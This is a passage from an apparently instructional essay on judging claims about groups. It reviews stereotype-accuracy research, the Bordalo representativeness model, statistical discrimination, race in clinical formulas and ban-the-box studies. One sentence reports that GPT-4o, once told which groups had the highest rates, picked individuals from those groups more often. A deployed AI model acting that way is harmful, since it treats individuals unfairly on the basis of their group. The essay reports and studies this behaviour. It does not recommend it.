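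Bian and Cimpian support the first half by pointing out that many more people would agree that "Asians are good at maths" than that "Asians are right-handed", even though they know right-handedness is more common. Generic beliefs also survive contrary evidence. In one experiment, four-year-olds heard that pagons, an unfamiliar kind of creature, were friendly. Those who then saw an unfriendly pagon expected new pagons to be friendly as often as those who hadn't seen one.

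For the second half, Bian and Cimpian cite a 2012 study by Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg, who asked people what they expected of an unfamiliar member of a category. Participants' estimates of how common a trait was helped predict their expectations, but whether they accepted the generic statement had a 53 percent larger effect. Bian and Cimpian call their conclusion from this "admittedly bold" and ask for more research.

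Jussim replies that they have assumed what they needed to show. They offer no data on what proportion of stereotypes are generic, and they infer that beliefs are inaccurate because a mental process might make them so, without checking any beliefs against reality. Accepting a generic also doesn't commit anyone to a universal claim. Jussim agrees that "Alaska is cold" while knowing that Juneau often reaches 70 degrees Fahrenheit. He adds that people's estimates of statistics about groups are more than weakly related to the real figures, which would not be the case if people had little grasp of those statistics.

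That last argument doesn't answer Bian and Cimpian, who accept that most people could report the relevant statistics but doubt that people use this knowledge. Jussim's reply does not address the study by Khemlani and colleagues. But he is right about the missing data. For example, Bian and Cimpian state that more people believe the generic "Muslims are terrorists" than "Muslims are female". According to Jussim, the source they cite relies on quotations from politicians and a rise in hate crimes after the September 11, 2001 attacks, neither of which measures how many people hold either belief.

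Bian and Cimpian's first argument also has a gap. If a generic is not about numbers, a mismatch with the numbers does not make it inaccurate. Their case would be stronger if it relied on Cimpian's earlier finding that listeners take an unfamiliar generic to cover nearly the whole group, because that belief is about numbers and can be false.

A single study could settle much of this. Researchers would ask the same people, about the same real groups and traits:

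1. whether they accept the generic;
2. what share of the group, and of a comparison group, they think has the trait;
3. what they expect of a group member they know nothing else about.

The researchers would then compare the answers with good records. If Jussim is right, people's estimates will be fairly accurate and will account for most of what they expect of strangers. If Bian and Cimpian are right, accepting the generic will move those expectations further from the true rates, even among people who give the same estimates. A separate study could count how often people use generics when they talk about groups in ordinary conversation, which neither side has measured.

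Graders don't have to wait for that study, because they are judging sentences and not the beliefs in a writer's head.

### Right about direction, wrong about size

Both sides could accept that people often know which group has more of a trait but misjudge how much more. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) offers a mathematical account of how this happens. It builds on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's proposal that a trait seems representative of a group when it is much more common there than in a comparison group. Bordalo and colleagues assume that representative types come to mind first and so get too much weight.

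One example is the belief that Florida residents are elderly. Only about 17 percent are over 65, and the largest age group is 19 to 44. But over-65s are the age group most overrepresented in Florida compared with the rest of the country, so people associate them with the state.

Let p(t) be the true share of the group that is of type t, and q(t) the share of the comparison group. In one version of the model, the perceived share is

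perceived p(t) = p(t) × [p(t) / q(t)]^θ ÷ Σ p(s) × [p(s) / q(s)]^θ

The sum runs over all types s and makes the perceived shares add up to 100 percent. The parameter θ (theta) is zero or more and sets how strongly representativeness distorts the belief. When θ is zero, the perceived share equals the true share.

Suppose 17 percent of Floridians and 13 percent of people elsewhere are elderly, non-elderly people count as one type, and θ is 1. The weighted figure for elderly Floridians is 0.17 × (0.17 / 0.13), or 0.222. For non-elderly Floridians it is 0.83 × (0.83 / 0.87), or 0.792. Dividing 0.222 by the total of 1.014 gives a perceived elderly share in Florida of 21.9 percent. The same calculation with the groups reversed lowers the perceived elderly share elsewhere.

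| θ | Perceived share in Florida | Perceived share elsewhere | Perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 13.0% | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 21.9% | 9.8% | 12.1 points |
| 2 | 27.8% | 7.4% | 20.4 points |

At θ = 1, the believer correctly thinks Florida has the larger share and misjudges that share by only about five points, but thinks the gap is three times its actual size.

With a larger true difference, the distortion can turn a minority into a majority. Among young drivers in fatal crashes, 39 percent of males and 20 percent of females were speeding. At θ = 1, people would believe the shares were 62 and 9 percent. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured θ for beliefs about drivers, but it shows how someone could start from a true comparison and end up believing that most of these young men were speeding.

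The model also predicts when stereotypes will mislead most. If two groups have the same ranking of types from most to least common, the most common type cannot be the most distinctive one for both groups, so people picture at least one group by a less common trait. Bordalo and colleagues apply this to ethnic stereotypes about crime and terrorism, which leave out that most people in every group are honest and peaceful. The stereotype that Swedes are blond is more accurate because most Swedes are blond.

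Another prediction is that beliefs about a group change with the comparison group. In a laboratory test, Bordalo and colleagues kept a set of everyday objects the same and changed only the set shown beside it. Participants' estimates for the unchanged set moved towards whatever distinguished it from the new set. In two surveys of American political attitudes, people exaggerated the differences between the parties, and the exaggeration depended on how representative the positions were.

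However, the two-type version of the model can only produce exaggeration, whereas Eagly and Hall found that people underestimate sex differences in occupations and academic performance. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on race and gender is mixed, and that other habits of memory matter, such as people recalling what they have met recently or often. The model is therefore a good reason to check the size of a claim separately from its direction, but it doesn't justify assuming that every claim is too strong.

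Jussim and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Chan and colleagues as showing that stereotypes about age and personality are highly accurate, while Bordalo and colleagues cite it among the evidence that people exaggerate age differences. Both can be right, because the correlation between believed and actual differences stays high when people overstate every difference in proportion.

### When the criterion is the problem

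So far we have treated the criterion as the truth, but it is itself a measurement, and the choice of criterion can greatly change the result. In research on national character, similar beliefs look almost worthless when checked against questionnaires but accurate when checked against behaviour. One possible reason is that people rate their own punctuality relative to their compatriots, which would hide a difference between countries.

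Official figures have a different weakness, because they record what an institution did as well as what people did. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group carry an illegal drug. Police search 400 people at random in the first group and 200 in the second, and they arrest about 40 carriers in the first and 20 in the second. The arrest record shows twice as many offenders in the first group, but "Members of this group are twice as likely to carry drugs" is false, because the same share of each group carries them. "Police arrest members of this group for drugs twice as often" is true, and a reader who wants to know about policing may need it. The grader should check whether the sentence describes what the record measures.

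Crash data are less prone to this problem, though not free of it. Police are very unlikely to overlook a fatal crash because of who was driving. But the speeding figures depend partly on what officers wrote in their reports, and an officer who expects young men to speed may be more likely to record speeding when the driver is a young man.

A source can also go out of date. Jussim and colleagues cite a 1988 publication for their claim that young men get into far more accidents than young women. Young men still have more fatal crashes, but a 1988 source can't establish the current ratio. An older study of risk-taking could also overstate the difference between men and women among today's new drivers. *Sex differences in personality traits are shrinking among younger generations* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a global analysis of survey data in which gaps between men and women in trust and willingness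 to take risks were narrower among younger people.

### Why a difference exists

A good criterion can show that two groups differ without explaining why. In a 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Christa Nater, David Miller, Eagly and Sabine Sczesny examined where beliefs about the sexes come from. They used opinion polls of more than 25,000 people from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023, according to the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*.

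In every nation, most respondents described men as more ambitious and courageous, and women as more affectionate and socially skilled. In most nations, they rated the sexes as equal in intelligence and creativity. More people saw women as the caring sex in countries where women cluster in care and service jobs, and more people saw the sexes as equally competent in countries where women earn a larger share of degrees.

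Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* quotes Eagly as saying, "Gender stereotypes are not fiction." The polls support the narrower claim that beliefs about traits go along with social roles. They did not measure whether women are more caring, and people who see a woman working as a nurse may infer kindness from her job. So "most childcare workers are women" could be accurate, but "women are more caring" would still need its own evidence.

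Eagly leaves open whether men and women continue to do different work because of nature, nurture or both. People can also make a belief about a group come true by acting on it. A grader who has confirmed a difference should accept "women are more likely to work in childcare" but ask for separate evidence if the text adds "because they are born to it" or "because employers keep them out of other jobs", since the employment figures support neither causal claim.

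### Five verdicts

True and false are not enough labels for results like these. A grader can use five labels, and should record the source, population and date of the evidence for each one.

| Verdict | When to use it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Good evidence agrees with the claim in direction and size | A source for the same group, comparison and measure, with the year of the data |
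| Right direction but exaggerated | The difference exists but is smaller than claimed | The same details, with the true size beside the claimed one |
| Unsupported | The claim is checkable, but the evidence is missing, weak or about something else | Where the grader looked, which population the nearest evidence covers, its date, and what is missing |
| False | Good evidence contradicts the claim | A source that covers the population and period in the claim, not merely a similar group |
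| Uncheckable | No criterion exists, or the sentence expresses a norm or a feeling | The reason, and for a missing criterion the date of the search, since someone may later collect the data |

Keeping "unsupported" separate from "false" protects true claims, because a judge that calls a claim false whenever it fails to find a source will delete facts that a better search would have supported. "Uncheckable" covers sentences such as "girls should wear pink", which Jussim and colleagues exclude from accuracy research because no data could confirm or refute them.

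Claims can also understate a difference. "Young men are slightly more likely to be in a fatal crash" is too weak when their rate per licensed driver is 2.8 times as high. A grader can put this in the same category as exaggerated claims, since both get the direction right but the size wrong, and note whether the claim overstates or understates the difference.

Sentence B is easy to grade because it only rounds the US road safety agency's figures for 2024. Sentence A needs a verdict for each reading. To compare young men with young women, the grader also has to multiply the speeding shares by the crash rates in B, because the shares apply only to drivers in fatal crashes. This gives about 22 speeding drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 licensed young men and about 4 per 100,000 licensed young women, a ratio of more than five to one.

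Some of that gap exists because young men drive more miles. With the per-mile crash ratio of 1.8, the figure would be roughly 3.5, if the speeding shares also hold for the slightly different ages and years in the mileage data. Biased police reports could not easily explain the whole gap, because the per-mile ratio would still be 1.8 even if the same share of each sex had been speeding.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
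|---|---|---|
| B as written | Supported | Road safety agency; US licensed drivers aged 15 to 20; 2024 |
| B with its two figures swapped | False | The same |
| "Mile for mile, young men are in three times as many fatal crashes as young women" | Right direction but exaggerated | Insurers' research institute; US drivers aged 16 to 19; 2022; the ratio is 1.8 |
| A, read as "more often than young women" | Supported, for speeding in fatal crashes | Road safety agency; US drivers aged 15 to 20; 2024 |
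| A, read as "most young men" | Unsupported | The same source counts crashes, not reckless drivers |
| A, read as "reckless by nature" | Unsupported | Crash counts do not identify causes |
| A, read as "real young men drive fast" | Uncheckable | A norm |

"Most young men drive recklessly" is unsupported rather than false, because crash data can't show how many young men drive dangerously without crashing. A survey of driving habits or data from in-car devices could answer that, provided the researchers first defined "recklessly". Calling A as a whole "right direction but exaggerated" would also require a measured share to compare with "most", which the crash figures don't provide.

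## Ask whether the group fact improves the decision

Sentence B, on fatal crash rates, is well supported, but how much it helps depends on the decision. A road planner choosing where to aim a safety campaign can use it directly. In a state with 200,000 licensed young men, B implies that about 74 more of them are in fatal crashes each year than would be at young women's rate. B helps much less in predicting whether a particular young man will be in a fatal crash. His chance is about 0.06 percent a year, compared with 0.02 percent for a young woman, so predicting no fatal crash is almost certain to be right for either of them.

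Economists have studied for half a century how far a fact about a group should affect a judgement of one member. They call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses a visible trait, such as race or sex, as a proxy for a relevant trait that is harder to observe. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, contrast this with discrimination from dislike of a group. The simplest model of statistical discrimination shows how much accuracy a decision-maker loses when a person's group is hidden.

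### The employer's best guess

Edmund Phelps proposed the model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated it more clearly. An employer wants to know an applicant's skill, q, but sees only a test score, y, which also contains random error, u:

y = q + u

The employer also knows the applicant's group and the group's average skill, a. A sensible estimate starts at the group average and moves some fraction γ (gamma) of the way towards the score:

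estimate = a + γ(y − a) = γy + (1 − γ)a

To find the best fraction, subtract the estimate from the true skill, which leaves an error of (1 − γ)(q − a) − γu. If skill and test error are unrelated, the mean squared error is

(1 − γ)² Var(q) + γ² Var(u)

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean, here within one group. The expression is smallest when

γ = Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(u)]

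γ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. It is 1 for a perfect test, when the employer should ignore the group, and 0 for a worthless test, when the employer has only the group average to use. At the best γ, the mean squared error is Var(q)(1 − γ).

Suppose two groups of equal size have average skills of 100 and 95, with a variance of 100 within each group (a standard deviation of 10). If the employer can't see the group, the best simple rule treats everyone as coming from one population with a mean of 97.5 and a variance of 106.25. The extra 6.25 comes from the gap between the two averages.

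| Standard deviation of test error | γ | Difference in estimates for two people with the same score | Mean squared error, group known | Mean squared error, group hidden | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 106.3 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 8.26 | 8.30 | 0.5% |

A group fact loses value as information about the individual improves. With the noisier of the last two tests, knowing the person's group cuts the error from 51.5 to 50. Switching to the better test cuts it to about 8, with or without the group fact. An employer who cares about accuracy should therefore spend money on a better test before considering the group.

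Hiding the group also changes few decisions. Suppose the employer hires anyone with an estimated skill of at least 105, and the test error has a standard deviation of 10. Members of the higher-scoring group need a score of 110 and members of the other group need 115. If the employer can't see the group, everyone needs about 112. Only people who score between 110 and 115 can get a different result, and about 4 percent of all applicants do. With the better test, that falls to about 0.6 percent.

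These small numbers depend on a small gap between the groups' averages, half a standard deviation. If the averages were 20 points apart, hiding the group would raise the error by 33 percent with the noisier test and by about 4 percent with the better one. A grader using the model therefore needs to know the size of the gap, the spread within each group, and the quality of the other evidence.

The average error also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. With the noisier test, people whose true skill is 110 get an average estimate of 105 if they belong to the first group and 102.5 if they belong to the second. Aigner and Cain don't count this as economic discrimination, because each group as a whole earns what it produces. But a skilled worker in the second group still earns less than an equally skilled worker in the first.

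Group membership can matter even when the averages are equal, because the useful group fact may be how well the test measures each group. Suppose both groups average 100, but γ is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, which the test measures less well. A score of 120 then justifies an estimate of 116 in the first group and only 110 in the second. A score of 80 justifies an estimate of 84 in the first group and 90 in the second. If the employer hires only the applicants with the highest estimates, the first group gets most of the jobs, although the two groups are equally skilled on average.

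### Why a rare disease is different

The group difference in Sentence D, on sickle cell disease, is far larger. CDC estimates that the disease occurs in one in 365 Black births and one in 16,300 Hispanic births, which is a difference of a factor of about 45. A hypothetical test gives the right answer for 99 percent of babies with the disease (its sensitivity) and 99 percent of babies without it (its specificity).

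Among 365,000 Black babies, 1,000 would have the disease and the test would find 990 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 364,000, or 3,640. A positive result would be right 990 times out of 4,630, or about 21 percent of the time. Among Hispanic babies, the test would give about 163,000 false alarms for every 990 correct positives, so a positive result would be right about 0.6 percent of the time.

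Better evidence eventually makes the group irrelevant, but this takes much longer than in the hiring example. If a laboratory could repeat the test and the errors were independent, the baby's chance of having the disease would rise as follows.

| Positive results in a row | Base rate of 1 in 365 | Base rate of 1 in 16,300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| One | 21% | 0.6% |
| Two | 96% | 38% |
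| Three | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A doctor who ignored the base rate after two positive results would be badly wrong about one of these babies. A real test that is wrong once is often wrong again on the same patient, so it would take even more results before the base rate stopped mattering.

The rates need checking before anyone relies on them. The one in 365 figure rests on data from 2007. In *Birth Prevalence of Sickle Cell Disease and County-Level Social Vulnerability*, Kayle, Blewer and colleagues (2024) used newborn screening records from 11 states for 2016 to 2020 and found the disease in one in 350 Black newborns and one in 2,070 newborns overall. They warn that the rate for Black newborns may be slightly too high, because they counted Black Hispanic babies among the cases but not among the births. At one in 350, a single positive result would be right 22 percent of the time, so the newer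 figure changes little.

The groups also need checking. D compares Black and White newborns, but the rate of one in 16,300 is for Hispanic babies, so attributing it to White babies would be wrong even if their rate turned out to be similar. The 11-state records imply a rate of very roughly one in 17,500 for all newborns who are not Black. This supports the direction of D but doesn't give a separate rate for White babies.

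US hospitals don't need D to decide which babies to test, because every state has screened all newborns since 2006. A couple planning a child may need it. At the rates of sickle cell trait that CDC found among Black and White newborns, and if people chose partners without regard to the trait, both partners would carry the gene in about one in 190 Black couples and one in 110,000 White couples. That is a good reason for a leaflet to tell Black couples about carrier tests. Once tests show that both partners carry the sickle gene, they no longer need D, because each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the gene from both parents, whatever their race.

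### Race in clinical formulas

Medicine offers a large natural experiment in removing group facts. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from standard formulas for lung function, kidney function, some heart risks and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

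The best argument for keeping race in some formulas resembles the case of the unequal test. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) compared two formulas for the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern US, most of them recruited at community health centres. Both formulas used age, sex, lifestyle, past screening and family history, and one also used race.

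A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent among White participants and made no detectable difference among Black participants. Black participants were also more likely to answer that they didn't know their family history. "No family history" is therefore less reassuring in a Black patient's record, but a formula that omits race gives it the same weight for every patient.

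The formula without race underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White ones. Adding race barely improved the ranking of individuals, as the chance that the formula would rank a Black participant who developed cancer above one who did not rose only from 60.8 to 61.1 percent. But the share of Black participants in the half of the sample rated at higher risk, who would be screened first, rose from 66 to 74 percent, compared with 69 percent of the whole sample. Poor records do not explain all of that shift. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 38 percent higher odds of cancer than White participants, which Zink and colleagues attribute partly to unequal screening, care and environments.

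More accurate estimates often change few decisions. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found that race and ethnicity made risk estimates substantially more accurate but brought only modest clinical gains. Most people got the same recommendation either way, and for those whose recommendation changed, screening was only slightly better or worse than not screening. The same team's *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025) adds that the benefit may be larger when care is rationed. So a grader should ask whether a group fact improves prediction, how many decisions it would change, and how much each change matters.

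The kidney formula shows why doctors might remove race. Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when they work poorly. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the older US equation raised the result for Black patients by about 16 percent, on the conjecture that greater muscle mass gave them more creatinine. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that US patients start to earn waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls below 20. The adjustment would have raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, so the patient would not have started to earn waiting time until the disease got worse.

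The adjustment was also too large. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates with direct measurements. HealthDay News (2021) reported that the old equation overstated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in other patients.

But deleting race from a creatinine formula creates other errors. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* reports that accounting for either body composition or creatinine excretion, two possible explanations for the racial difference in creatinine, did not remove the misclassification caused by dropping race. Estimates based on cystatin C, a different substance in the blood, were accurate for Black patients without using race. Inker and colleagues likewise found that race-free equations using both substances were more accurate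 than those using only one, with smaller differences between Black and other patients. This fits the signal model, because a better individual measure replaced the group fact.

A group adjustment developed in one population may also fail in another. In an English cohort with moderate kidney disease, removing the factor for Black patients from older equations did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people, according to *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*. The claim "Black patients have higher creatinine" may be true of the US samples researchers studied but mislead a doctor in London.

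US transplant policy switched to race-neutral estimates in 2022, and hospitals also had to recalculate waiting time for Black patients already on the list. At the hospital described in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible patients gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time. Another 104 gained none because the hospital lacked the laboratory records to support a change.

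The same fact about a group's lung function can help in one decision and harm in another. Doctors compare the amount of air a patient can blow out with the amount they expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Average readings are lower among Black Americans, so formulas that include race give a lower expected amount for them. That can protect a Black job applicant, whose lower reading then counts as normal. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency required such an adjustment for cotton workers to prevent discrimination in hiring. In a clinic, the same adjustment can make damage from polluted air or dangerous work look normal and delay a diagnosis.

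Taking race out does not settle how much of the difference is damage. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show this with a simple ratio:

φ = (averaged prediction − Black prediction) / (White prediction − Black prediction)

Suppose the older formula predicts 4.0 litres for a White patient and 3.5 for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height, and the new formula predicts 3.81 for both. Then φ is 0.31 / 0.5, or 0.62. The new formula moves the Black patient's prediction 62 percent of the way to the older White prediction, as if harmful exposures caused 62 percent of the gap. These volumes are invented, but 62 percent is the figure Adibi and Sadatsafavi obtained from US survey data. It resulted from the averaging, and no one chose it as an estimate of the harm.

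### Beliefs that make themselves true

The discussion so far has treated the group average as a fixed fact that a decision-maker can use or ignore. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents a model in which the employer's belief about a group helps create that average. The model builds on earlier work by the economist Kenneth Arrow. An invented example shows how it works.

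Two groups of workers are alike in every way. A promotion is worth $10,000 to any worker. Training for it costs between nothing and $10,000, and workers' costs are spread evenly over that range. Employers can't see who has trained, so they use a test. Trained workers clearly pass 40 percent of the time, untrained workers clearly fail 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. Promoting an untrained worker costs an employer four times what promoting a trained one earns, so employers promote only people who are at least 80 percent likely to have trained.

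1. Employers believe that 80 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2 have trained.
2. By Bayes' rule, a group 1 worker with an unclear result is 92 percent likely to have trained, and the employer promotes that worker. A group 2 worker with the same result is only 67 percent likely to have trained, and stays put.
3. For group 1, training raises the chance of promotion from 20 to 100 percent, which is worth $8,000. The 80 percent of workers who can train for less than that do so.
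4. For group 2, training raises the chance from zero to 40 percent, which is worth $4,000, so only 40 percent train.

Both beliefs turn out to be correct, so an auditor who checked the figures would find no mistake. The employer promotes 84 percent of group 1 and 16 percent of group 2. But if employers had started with the higher belief about both groups, 80 percent of each would have trained.

A claim such as "fewer workers in group 2 have the training" is then true and improves the employer's next decision, but using it that way also keeps the gap going. A policymaker needs the same figure to see that something is discouraging group 2 from training. In either case, it would be wrong to read the figure as evidence that group 2 is less talented.

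The model doesn't prove that any real gap arose this way. Fang and Moro note that the result requires more than one stable outcome, which depends on the costs and the test. The model explains why a gap lasts better than how it began. Forcing employers to change may not be enough. Coate and Loury prove that quotas remove employers' initial false belief in some cases, but in others employers meet the quota by lowering the standard for group 2, which again weakens that group's reason to train.

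In laboratory hiring games run by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), a subsidy for hiring the disfavoured workers almost eliminated discrimination. When the subsidy ended, discrimination mostly returned to its old level, partly because the players' beliefs had changed slowly.

A grader can check whether this danger applies to a claim by asking whether acting on the belief could change the fact. An employer who expects workers to be untrained can change how many people train, but a doctor who expects sickle cell disease cannot change which genes a baby inherits.

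### Mistaken beliefs that look rational

Aigner and Cain assume that employers know the true group averages, because firms that misjudge workers would lose out to firms that judge them correctly. They concede in a footnote that this argument fails if all current and potential employers make the same error. A widely shared stereotype could easily be such an error, since a firm that believes it doesn't lose out to rivals that believe it too.

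Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, argue that researchers often overlook this possibility. They tend to sort discrimination into two kinds, dislike and accurate use of statistics, and a mistaken belief can look like either. The hiring model makes the problem concrete. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an employer rates members of one group 2.5 points lower than others with the same score. That could have at least three explanations:

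| What the employer believes | True gap between the groups | What is going on |
|---|---|---|
| The groups differ by 5 points | 5 points | Accurate statistical discrimination |
| The groups differ by 5 points | None | Inaccurate statistical discrimination |
| The groups don't differ | None | Dislike, worth 2.5 points |

The ratings are identical in all three rows, and a better test only partly helps to tell the rows apart. If γ rises to 0.92, the difference falls to 0.4 points in the first two rows and stays at 2.5 in the third. A researcher who saw the difference fall could rule out pure dislike but still wouldn't know whether the employer's belief was true.

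Bohren and colleagues recommend separating the first two rows by asking decision-makers what they believe and comparing the answers with the facts. A researcher can also give them the correct figures and see whether they behave differently. This second method matters for rewriting because an accurate rate may reduce discrimination when readers hold an exaggerated belief about a group, and a rewriter that deletes the rate removes that correction.

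"Employers do it, and competition punishes mistakes" is therefore weak evidence that a group belief is accurate.

### What happened when employers lost information

"Ban the box" laws are a test of what people do when information is withheld. The box is the question on a job application about criminal convictions. Many US cities and states have barred employers from asking it until later in the hiring process, mainly to help people with records. Supporters also hoped to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

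For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious online job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. The applicants were all young men, but the researchers varied whether they had distinctively Black or White names and whether they had felony convictions.

Where employers asked about criminal records, applicants without one were 63 percent more likely to get a callback. Before the law banned the question, White applicants to employers that asked it received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After those employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43 percent. Agan and Starr think employers who could no longer see records used race to guess who had one, and that their guesses exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

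Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, looked for effects on actual employment. Using a monthly government household survey, they compared places that adopted the laws at different times. Among young Black men without a college degree, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5 percent.

That result has not held up as well. Burton and Wasser (2024), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the coding of the laws. The estimate from the monthly survey changed little, but they found no detectable effect on employment in a much larger annual survey. An effect as large as the monthly survey's estimate should have been easier to detect in the larger survey.

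The findings of the callback experiment and the larger survey can both be correct. Agan and Starr measured the first step of hiring at firms that changed their forms, whereas the surveys cover everyone with a job. Many firms never had a box, and a man who loses a callback at one firm may find work at another. There is good evidence that some employers rely on race when they have less information about an applicant, but much weaker evidence on whether the laws reduced Black men's employment overall.

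### From a data field to a sentence

These studies don't test whether deleting group statistics makes readers discriminate more. A ban-the-box law hides a fact about an individual, which employers replace with a belief about a group, whereas a rewriter that cuts B hides a fact about a group.

The closest match in rewriting is an edit that removes information about the individual but keeps the group label. Suppose an insurer's notes read "young man, five years without a claim", and a rewriter removes the driving record because it seems private but leaves "young man". The reader can now judge him only by his group. In the signal model, that edit lowers γ and gives the group average more weight, so a rewriter meant to prevent stereotyping should be especially cautious about cutting information about the individual.

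One lesson that does carry over to group facts is that withholding information doesn't make people neutral, because they keep their earlier beliefs. A parent who never sees B may assume that sons and daughters crash equally often, or that nearly all boys drive dangerously, and removing B corrects neither belief.

Three differences limit the comparison:

- An employer knows that the form has no box, while a reader usually can't tell that a sentence has gone. The employer can look for other evidence, and the reader has no reason to.
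- A formula without a field for race has no memory of race, although it may pick up related information. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite AI models that can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray in which people see no sign of it. A human reader brings beliefs about groups to every text.
- A hospital can run a formula with and without race on the same patients and count the errors. Nobody has run the equivalent test for sentences, giving some readers an article with a group statistic and others the edited version, then comparing how well both groups decide.

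Stating a group fact also has risks. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o which groups had the highest rates, it picked individuals from those groups more often. People may react similarly to the idea that group facts are useful. In *Statistical Discrimination and the Rationalization of Stereotypes*, Tilcsik (2021) ran a preregistered experiment with more than 2,000 people who had managerial experience. Those who read about the theory of statistical discrimination believed more strongly that stereotypes are accurate, were more accepting of stereotyping, and discriminated more by sex in a simulated hiring task. Reading a critical commentary on the theory reduced these effects.

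The economist William Spriggs had made a related complaint, according to Quartz, that the theory lets racism into economics by treating bigoted beliefs as the product of observation. Tilcsik's experiment gives that worry some support, but it tested an explanation of why using group information can be rational, and B offers no such explanation. Because participants did the simulation soon after reading, the experiment also can't show how long the effect lasts or whether managers would act on it in their own firms. The finding is a reason to state the limits of a group fact where the reader will use it, for example by saying that a driving record is better evidence than sex.

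### Matching the fact to the decision

A grader can now ask of each claim who is likely to use it, for what decision, and with what other evidence.

| Claim | Reader and decision | Other evidence | Does the group fact help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A parent deciding how closely to supervise a son | The son's behaviour | Hardly, because A gives no rate or comparison |
| B | A planner deciding where to aim a safety campaign | None on individual drivers | Yes, since the decision is about the group |
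| B | An insurer setting a price for new drivers | Little or no driving record | Yes, though less as a record builds up |
| C | An insurer deciding on one applicant | His driving record | No, because C turns a small risk into a certainty |
| D | A couple deciding whether to take a carrier test | Perhaps some family history | Yes |
| D | The same couple after both test positive | Their own results | No |

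B would help the parent in the first row somewhat, mostly in the first months, before the son has much of a record. Replacing A with B would therefore help the parent more than keeping or deleting A.

The grader often can't tell who will read a text. For a general article, it is enough that some likely readers would make better decisions if they knew the fact, as parents would with B. But someone reading a note in a person's file is judging that person, so the grader should look first for evidence about the individual, and accept a group fact only if the gap is large and that evidence is missing.

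If a group fact would not change any likely reader's decision, deleting it does those readers little harm, though it may still matter to someone who wants to understand the world. If it would improve a decision, that is a strong reason to keep it, but not always enough. For example, some laws forbid insurers to price by sex even when the crash figures are accurate.

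## Decide when a true claim is still wrong to state or use

A car insurer in the European Union may not charge a young man more because he is male, even if crash figures like those in B are accurate and would help set the price. A newspaper there may still print the figures. The law there restricts using a fact about a group much more than stating it, and a grader also needs to distinguish the two.

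### Stating, believing and treating

People can state a fact about a group, use it to form a belief about an individual, or treat the individual according to that belief.

| Act | Starting from B, the crash rates | Starting from C, "so he will crash" |
|---|---|---|
| Stating | A newspaper prints the two rates | An insurer's employee writes C in an applicant's file |
| Believing | A reader thinks that a young man, about whom she knows nothing else, runs a higher risk than a young woman | The employee is sure that the applicant will crash |
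| Treating | An insurer charges him more | The insurer turns him down |

B is good evidence for the reader's belief but no evidence for the employee's, because the risk it implies for any one driver is very small. We can reject C without a moral theory. But crash rates can't settle whether the insurer may charge the young man more, because that depends on who ought to bear the cost of a risk.

Graders can wrongly apply one verdict to all three acts. Some would delete B from a newspaper because an insurer might misuse it, and others would defend the insurer's price by pointing out that B is true.

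Stating a claim and believing it are still connected, but at least some rules about speech do not apply to belief. For example, a doctor may believe a diagnosis that she must not reveal. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, holds that people should not believe what they must not assert, but the doctor's case suggests that a rule against stating B need not also be a rule against believing it.

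### Can a well-supported belief wrong someone?

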